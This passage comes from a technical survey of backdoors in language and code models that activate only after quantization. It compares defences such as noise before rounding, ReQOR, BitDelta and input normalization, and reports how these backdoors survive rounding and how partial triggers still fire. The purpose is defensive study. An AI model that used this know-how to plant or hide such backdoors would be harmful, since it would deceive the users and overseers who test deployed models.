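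Each result comes from a single run, and NLLB's INT8 rate was 56% in the main experiment but 84% in the transfer experiment. Both are reasons not to rely on the exact figures. All four models have about a billion parameters, and Dardini and colleagues make no claim about larger ones. However, Egashira and colleagues did produce conditioned behaviour in a model with seven billion parameters.

Switching quantizers is also a weak defence against an attacker who has planned for several of them. Each of Egashira and colleagues' code models misbehaved in all three formats tested. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites later attacks that work across GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF.

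Image steganographers exploit a known compressor in a similar way when they choose changes that will survive it, and their messages can also fail if the compressor behaves differently. But their message is already in the picture before compression, whereas a conditioned backdoor's target behaviour appears only after rounding. A closer parallel is the image-scaling attack, which Ma and colleagues mention, where an attacker exploits the step that shrinks a large picture before it reaches a model. A person can check for that attack by looking at the smaller picture, but checking a quantized model requires choosing prompts and running it.

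### Adding noise before rounding

A conditioned backdoor like those Egashira and colleagues studied depends on the weights falling in particular rounding cells, so a defender can try to disrupt it by adding random noise to the weights before quantizing them.

Egashira and colleagues tried this on the attacked Phi-2, whose 8-bit version wrote secure code only 18.5% of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 raised the figure to 32.6%, and 0.001 raised it to 97.5% without lowering the HumanEval score. At 0.01, the code was still secure, but the model solved only 13.8% of the HumanEval problems, down from 43.6% without noise. The standard deviation that worked, 0.001, was slightly larger than the average cell width of about 0.00075.

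That level is hard to choose without knowing what the attack does. Noise can also fail. In Hong and colleagues' image classifiers, noise as large as the 8-bit rounding error left the ASR at 97.8%. Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images reduced it to 11%, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

### What ordinary prompts reveal

A defender who has both the original and quantized versions of a model can give them the same harmless prompts and compare their internal activity. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) found that the two versions of an attacked model differed more than the two versions of a clean one. The attack therefore has measurable effects even on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. A defender usually has no clean copy of the model to show how large a difference to expect, so this comparison is not yet a detector.

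Comparing whole runs also mixes two effects. By the tenth layer, the quantized model's inputs already differ because of rounding in the first nine. Seo and colleagues separate the effects by taking a layer's input $X$ from the quantized model's run and passing it through both versions of that layer. With $W$ for the full-precision weights and $\hat W$ for the rounded ones, the outputs differ by

$$X(W-\hat W).$$

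These differences were larger in the three attacked models examined this way than in clean models, and they were more concentrated in a few directions (fixed patterns across the layer's outputs).

ReQOR collects the differences on 50 ordinary prompts, finds the main directions, and corrects the layer's output along them. If the columns of $B$ are the chosen directions, the repaired layer computes

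$$Y=X\hat W+X(W-\hat W)BB^{\mathsf T}.$$

If $B$ covered every direction, the result would be $XW$, the full-precision output. With fewer directions, the layer's output matches full precision along those directions and stays quantized along the rest. The correction has the same form as a LoRA adapter, with $(W-\hat W)B$ and $B^{\mathsf T}$ as its two thin matrices, but the defender calculates it directly instead of training it. The method requires no examples of the attack.

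The result depends heavily on which directions are restored. In three test cases, restoring the 32 main directions in each layer reduced the ASR to zero. Restoring 32 random directions from the same set of differences left it at 12% to 85%, not far below the undefended 18% to 89%. One direction per layer was enough if it came from the output differences, whereas the main direction of the raw weight error $W-\hat W$ left an average ASR of 30%. A small weight error can have a large effect if the inputs align with it, as in the earlier single-layer calculation.

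### ReQOR and its rivals

Seo and colleagues compared ReQOR with five other methods on models that, once quantized, inserted a brand name, refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones. The main results below, calculated from their figures, are averages over four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A separate test covers the outlier attack, which relies on a few oversized weights, and includes a seven-billion-parameter model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last column gives the change in points from the undefended quantized models in the main test.

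| Defence | What it adjusts | ASR, main attacks | ASR, outlier attack | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 68.2% | – |
| Noise of 0.001 | All weights | 1.0% | 58.7% | −0.7 |
| QVec | Overall shift caused by rounding | 0.9% | 65.6% | −6.9 |
| QuantGuard | Rounding choices | 2.3% | 69.4% | +0.3 |
| FlipGuard | Weights with large rounding errors | 6.7% | Not tested | −1.9 |
| L²QER-style | Layer outputs, to recover accuracy | 19.7% | Not tested | +2.2 |
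| ReQOR, 32 directions | Layer outputs | 1.7% | 6.9% | +1.3 |
| ReQOR, all observed directions | Layer outputs | 0.9% | 0.3% | +2.2 |

Several methods nearly eliminated the main attacks, so ReQOR's advantage on those attacks is mostly better clean utility. Its advantage on the outlier attack is much larger. QuantGuard can only use values that the quantizer can represent, and an outlier distorts those values. ReQOR adds a higher-precision correction to them, so the distortion does not limit it.

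Recovering accuracy is not enough to eliminate the attack. The L²QER-style method raised MMLU scores as much as full ReQOR did but left an attack success rate of about 20%.

The full version of ReQOR increased the average model size from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes. The same models take up 9.74 gibibytes at 32 bits, so they would need about 4.87 at 16 bits, and a user could run the 16-bit model in the same space instead. The version with 32 directions is more practical because it adds only about 3% to the size, but the outlier attack still worked on 22% to 29% of harmful requests in the 4-bit versions of the seven-billion-parameter model.

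ReQOR also relies on the full-precision model behaving well. If a model has a backdoor that already works at full precision, moving the quantized version closer to the original would tend to preserve it. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR on insecure code or against attackers who try to keep the differences small on ordinary prompts. Their results are encouraging for code models but do not show that ReQOR would repair the models that Egashira and colleagues attacked.

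### Testing the version that will run

Checking for a conditioned backdoor requires testing the quantized model rather than the full-precision one. Dardini and colleagues say that testing the exact quantized models would have exposed the target behaviour in all their experiments, and Egashira and colleagues also advise users to test quantized models before deploying them. Users still have practical reasons to inspect only the full-precision model. Ma and colleagues point out that inspecting it once seems to cover every later format, while testing each quantized version separately multiplies the work. Most detectors are also built for full-precision models and can fail on 8-bit ones.

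A useful check is to run both versions on the same prompts with the same settings. *AGENTQ* (2026) did this with a model that can call software tools. When asked to calculate the return on an investment, the 16-bit model made the correct call and stopped in all ten runs. In all ten of its runs, the NF4 version made the correct call but also called a tool that the request did not need. The model always chose its most likely output, so the ten runs are closer to one observation than to ten. Still, only the precision had changed, so quantization is the clear cause.

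For a code model, the test should scan the generated code for security flaws as well as check that it works. It also needs enough prompts to catch rare misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves on 1% of relevant prompts, about 300 independent prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The test should use the exact file and settings that will be deployed, because another 4-bit version may behave differently. If the model uses an adapter, the tester should load it together with the quantized base. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* describes an attack that leaves the base untouched and uses an adapter that causes harmful behaviour when someone quantizes the base. Chen and colleagues also warn that a compromised quantization tool could add a backdoor without changing the original model.

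Someone who has only the 4-bit file cannot make the paired comparison or apply ReQOR, but can still test the file directly. That can find insecure code that appears on ordinary requests, as it does in Egashira and colleagues' models. It would probably miss a backdoor that needs a secret trigger as well as quantization, like the ones in Ma and colleagues' image classifiers.

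## Where weights differ from pixels

Rounding a weight uses the same arithmetic as rounding a cosine coefficient in JPEG, but the results are used differently. People look at a picture or run a decoder on it, while a model uses its weights to compute its output.

### Weights are both carrier and decoder

The decoder for a message hidden in a photograph is kept separately, so JPEG compression can damage the photograph without affecting the decoder. A backdoored model has no separate decoder, because the same weights detect the trigger, connect it to the target behaviour and produce the output. Quantization rounds all of these weights.

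Take two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, and ignore the nonlinear step between them. If rounding adds errors $E_1$ and $E_2$, the output for an input $x$ becomes

$$x(W_1+E_1)(W_2+E_2)=xW_1W_2+xE_1W_2+xW_1E_2+xE_1E_2.$$

The term $xE_1W_2$ represents a damaged signal passing through an intact second layer, much like a compressed picture reaching its decoder. The term $xW_1E_2$ represents an intact signal passing through a damaged second layer, which has no counterpart in the image case. If each layer independently adds an error a tenth the size of the signal, the total error is about 14% of the signal.

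A damaged decoder can also make the ASR misleading. Dabholkar and colleagues report that after 4-bit quantization, the ShieldGemma 2 model that Claude Mythos 5.2 had edited rated every image "Safe". This was also the attacker's target, so the raw ASR would have been 100% even though the trigger no longer made any difference.

It is hard to protect the "decoder" part of a network separately. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 8-bit image classifiers, which returned one type of operation at a time to floating point. This reversed some of the decisions that quantization had changed, but no single type of operation accounted for all of them. It also changed some decisions that quantization had left alone, because the remaining settings suited the fully quantized model.

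When a backdoored LoRA adapter is kept separate from a 4-bit base model, quantization leaves the attacker's change intact but rounds the base weights that have to work with it. Lossy image compression, by contrast, alters the data that carries the payload.

### What the compression is meant to preserve

A message hidden in an image has to be faint to stay invisible, so it often ends up in the detail that JPEG discards. A backdoor goes unnoticed as long as the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so the weight changes that create it need not be small compared with the quantization step.

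Quantizers are meant to preserve what the model computes, and the backdoor is part of that. Unlike GPTQ and AWQ, the bitsandbytes formats use no sample text, as Fang and colleagues point out, so they preserve the computation only indirectly. They still work well for ordinary coding. Across the models Fang and colleagues tested, performance on unaltered prompts fell by an average of 0.36% at 8 bits and 1.19% at 4 bits.

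In *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained four chat models so that, when a trigger appeared, they would either begin an answer with a fixed sentence or comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter, so the quantizer must have rounded the backdoors. Across 24 combinations of model, target and training length, GPTQ and 8-bit rounding each changed the attack success rate by at most four percentage points. With 100 test prompts per combination, differences that small could easily be chance.

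Backdoors may also depend on the same parts of the model as ordinary behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues planted pairs of jailbreak backdoors with different triggers and measured how each trigger shifted the model's internal activations. From the middle layers onward, the shifts pointed in similar directions, with cosines of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers as different as a made-up word and a writing style. The researchers acknowledge that some of this similarity may come from similar replies. But if many triggers act on the same internal switch between refusing and complying, it would be hard to break that switch by rounding without also affecting ordinary refusals.

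### From rounding errors to a choice of token

Compression usually degrades a photograph gradually. Quantizing a language model introduces rounding errors that pass through dozens of layers before the model selects a token, and these errors either change the token or leave it the same.

A model can also fail abruptly as noise in its weights increases. When Fang and colleagues added random noise to the weights of code models, noise below 0.001 made little difference, but at 0.005 and above the full-precision models collapsed. They report that quantized models withstood more noise. That comparison may be unfair, because the test added noise only to trainable parameters, which normally exclude weights that bitsandbytes has quantized.

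Suppose a triggered prompt gives the first token of the target behaviour a probability of 0.60 and the next most likely token 0.30. After rounding, the probabilities are 0.48 and 0.42. Greedy decoding still picks the target, so the ASR stays the same even though its lead has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.06. With slightly more noise, the probabilities become 0.44 and 0.46, and the attack fails.

The ASR therefore stays the same through most of the weakening and then drops all at once. Hussain and colleagues' payload signal can detect the earlier loss, and so can random sampling, which would already produce the target 48% of the time instead of 60%.

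Felicio (2026) proved in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the leading token can lose its place only if the total probability that moves between tokens is at least half its lead. In the example, at least 0.15 has to move. The milder rounding moves 0.12 and the harsher one 0.16.

Felicio also measured 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. The share of tokens whose top choice changed was typically close to the average probability moved, with a median ratio of 1.05. On Python solutions, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight models, but 0.91 for another model tested later. So if rounding moves an average of 2% of the probability, about 2% of the top choices will change.

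Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, give a formula for individual decisions. Let $m$ be the lead of one option over another, measured as a difference in scores, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the changes that quantization makes to such leads. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero,

$$P(\text{choice changes})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

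where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For next-token choices, the score difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of probabilities. A target at 0.60 against 0.30 has a lead of 0.69. With $\sigma=0.35$, it loses that lead about 2% of the time, and with $\sigma=0.70$ about 16% of the time. A target 20 times as likely as its rival has a lead of 3, and even the larger noise would overturn it only about once in 100,000 times.

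Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. In all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, it predicted somewhat more changed decisions than they observed, and at least 89% of the changes came from leads smaller than $2\sigma$. The formula was less reliable for language models that judged pairs of answers. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. A code model is more like those judges than like a reward model, so the formula is only a rough guide to how quantization affects a code backdoor.

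Model size also matters. Within one family of reward models, the noise from 4-bit rounding fell from 34% of the typical spread in leads at 0.6 billion parameters to 10% at 8 billion. That fits Min and colleagues' results for the two sizes of CodeLlama, though they tested only one model of each size.

Rounding noise can help an attacker. Felicio found that, among close decisions, compression reduced the top token's lead only about half the time. This may help explain why 17 of the 60 comparisons described earlier showed a higher ASR at 4 bits. A net drop is still more likely, because a backdoor that usually works has more successes that noise can undo than failures it can reverse. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) reports another reason to expect a drop. On identical inputs, its 4-bit model had a smaller average gap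 between the two likeliest tokens than the 16-bit original.

Ordinary answers change for the same reason. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy fell by no more than about 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The answers that changed tended to have small leads over the next most likely answer. In one 70-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong answers, which had smaller leads on average.

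This suggests that tests of backdoors should compare triggered answers with ordinary answers that have equally small leads. A fall in attack success rate (ASR) shows that rounding is especially harmful to backdoors only if the triggered answers change more often. Without that comparison, the fall may just be due to the small leads.

The size of a decision's lead helps predict whether quantization will change it, but only if the quantized model still works. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, 8-bit conversions that preserved accuracy mostly changed decisions with small leads, while those that damaged accuracy also changed decisions with large leads. The broken models in Dabholkar and colleagues' tests are probably like the conversions that damaged accuracy.

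Ordinary backdoors in image classifiers seem to survive quantization by a wide margin. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), their attack success rate stayed close to 100% at every precision tested. But a code model has to make a separate prediction for every token, while a classifier makes only one per image. If each token in a ten-token command had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the whole command would be correct only 82% of the time. In practice, once the model has begun a familiar command, the later tokens are usually almost certain, so what matters most is whether it begins the command.

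### Redundancy that nobody designed

A steganographer makes a message robust by repeating it or adding an error-correcting code. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Each training step adjusts many weights to make the desired output more likely, so the result may not depend on any single weight.

In *BitDelta* (2024), Liu, Xiao and colleagues showed that the weight changes made by fine-tuning can be stored with little precision. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, then kept only the sign of each difference and one scale per matrix. They tuned the scales so that the compressed model's outputs matched the fine-tuned model's on ordinary internet text. For Llama-2-7B Chat, the MT-Bench score fell only from 6.56 to 6.47. The loss was larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 22.7% to 20.2%.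 *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) also found that the method loses some performance on GSM8K.

*DeltaDQ* (2024) compressed the weight changes from fine-tuning more than tenfold in most models by randomly dropping many of them, then rounded the rest to as little as one or two bits. If most of the changes can be dropped without much harm, the remaining ones must carry much of the same information.

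LoRA's changes to a model's weights are low-rank by construction, meaning that a few patterns across the weights can reproduce them. Changes from full fine-tuning don't fit that description well, though people often apply it to fine-tuning in general. Liu, Xiao and colleagues also tried to approximate Llama-2-7B Chat's changes with 128 such patterns per matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, storing these patterns at 16 bits takes exactly as much space as storing one sign per weight. The MT-Bench score fell to 5.85, much further than with the signs, so reproducing the changes must take many more patterns.

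Evidence about backdoors themselves is more mixed. Li and colleagues report that their pruning method, DeCNIP, cut the attack success rate by more than 95% by suppressing about 0.1% of a model's neurons, while the model kept an average of 97% of its ordinary performance. If the backdoors were fully redundant, suppressing so few neurons would not have weakened them so much.

However, DeCNIP first searches for the neurons that respond most strongly to trigger-like text, whereas rounding introduces small errors throughout the network. A network can tolerate such errors and still be vulnerable to the loss of a few well-chosen neurons. Even within a single neuron, independent rounding errors partly cancel.

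The weights may not reveal where a backdoor is. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) checked nine poisoned code models for a statistical signature that earlier work had found in backdoored image classifiers, and did not find it. They examined only the final classifier layer, so the backdoors could be spread widely across the weights or could sit in earlier layers.

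### Rounding only the fine-tuned change

Liu, Sun and colleagues applied BitDelta to their backdoored models. BitDelta leaves the base model at full precision and rounds only the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. The table gives each model's attack success rate (ASR) after its longest training run.

| Model | Target behaviour | No compression | GPTQ | 8 bits | Change reduced to 1 bit |
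|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed sentence | 95% | 94% | 94% | 9% |
| Llama-2-13B | Fixed sentence | 62% | 62% | 61% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed sentence | 83% | 86% | 83% | 34% |
| Qwen2-7B | Fixed sentence | 32% | 32% | 29% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Harmful replies | 47% | 49% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | Harmful replies | 65% | 66% | 65% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmful replies | 66% | 66% | 65% | 64% |
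| Qwen2-7B | Harmful replies | 76% | 77% | 75% | 16% |

Rounding only the weight change weakened these backdoors far more than rounding the whole model did, except for the harmful-reply backdoor in Mistral. Some of the backdoors were crude before compression. For example, the Llama-2-7B model in the top row also produced the fixed sentence on 54% of prompts without the trigger, which fell to 11% after compression.

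This result gives some support to the comparison with images, because the arithmetic of rounding helps explain it. When weights are evenly spread within their cells, rounding the whole model adds noise but preserves the attacker's change on average. By contrast, if the changes follow a bell curve, replacing each one with its sign times the average size shrinks the overall change along its own direction to $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of its original strength. Tuning the scale may restore some of the loss, but ordinary text provides little training signal for restoring a response to the trigger.

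Llama-2-7B answered 48.2% of a set of trivia questions before fine-tuning, 64.3% after training on the harmful backdoor data, and 59.2% after the weight change was reduced to one bit, so it kept about two thirds of its gain. Losing the other third could be tolerable for an ordinary ability and still make a backdoor's target token less likely than a rival token. This is an inference, since Liu, Sun and colleagues did not measure token probabilities.

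The comparison with images extends a little beyond rounding. A watermark detector checks whether a noisy sum exceeds a threshold, and a language model's choice of token similarly depends on whether one token's noisy score exceeds another's. But a watermark's designer can calculate the noise from the step size, whereas someone has to run a model to measure its noise, and the competing token's score changes too.

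Rounding the change in weights to one bit as a defence requires a trusted, full-precision copy of the base model, so it saves no memory for someone who runs only one model. Someone who downloads a finished 4-bit file cannot apply it directly.

### Compressing the input instead

Defending a model by compressing its input is closer to using JPEG against hidden messages than quantizing its weights is. A photograph containing a trigger is a cover with a hidden pattern, and the model is a separate decoder that JPEG leaves unchanged. Findings about hidden messages should therefore apply more directly to image triggers than to weights.

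With the JPEG standard's example table, whether a trigger survives depends on its shape as well as its strength. The flat-tone coefficient has a step of 16. Brightening a 4-by-4 square within one block by 100 levels moves that coefficient by 200, or more than 12 steps, so the square easily survives. Brightening the whole block by two levels moves it by 16, exactly one step, and that change survives too. A pattern of the fastest horizontal wave, also with an amplitude of two levels, moves its coefficient by about 11. The step there is 61, so rounding erases the pattern if the coefficient starts near zero. An attacker could also compress the poisoned training images, so that the model learns what the trigger looks like after JPEG.

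For source code, the equivalent is normalization, which rewrites a program in a standard form without changing what it does. An automatic formatter standardizes the layout, which removes a trigger made of unusual spacing, much as a word processor destroys a message hidden in double spaces. Deleting comments removes any triggers in them, and giving all variables standard names removes triggers in the original names. A tool can also delete dead code, which can never run or has no effect.

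Each of these steps is imperfect. A simple tool will delete a statement that runs only if 1 is greater than 2, but it may well keep one that runs only if $n^2+n$ is odd, which never happens for a whole number $n$. No tool can recognise every case of dead code. Replacing names with standard ones also removes clues that a code model uses to work out what a function is for, and deleting comments may delete the user's request.

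Many triggers for code models are outside the code. Hussain and colleagues put theirs in front of an English question, where a code formatter would not change it. A defender could paraphrase the request instead, but removing part of a trigger may not be enough. Li and colleagues tested this by giving backdoored chat models fragments of their triggers and counting how often the models answered harmful requests.

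| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Current year: 2024 (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

Each figure comes from 50 requests, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The models might also have given some of these answers without any trigger, because fine-tuning on harmful examples can weaken refusals generally. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' tests, one Qwen2-7B model complied with 84% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Even so, the backdoors clearly did not depend on an exact match. Position mattered more for some triggers. In Llama-2-7B, "Discussing OpenAI" worked 66% of the time at the start of a request but only 18% at the end.

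Paraphrasing can also cause errors on ordinary requests. Fang and colleagues paraphrased coding requests automatically by translating them into German and back. In one request, "a given number of lists" became "a specified number of lists". DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had solved the original problem, but after this change its full-precision version returned the length of the outer list instead of counting the lists inside it. The quantized version still solved the problem.
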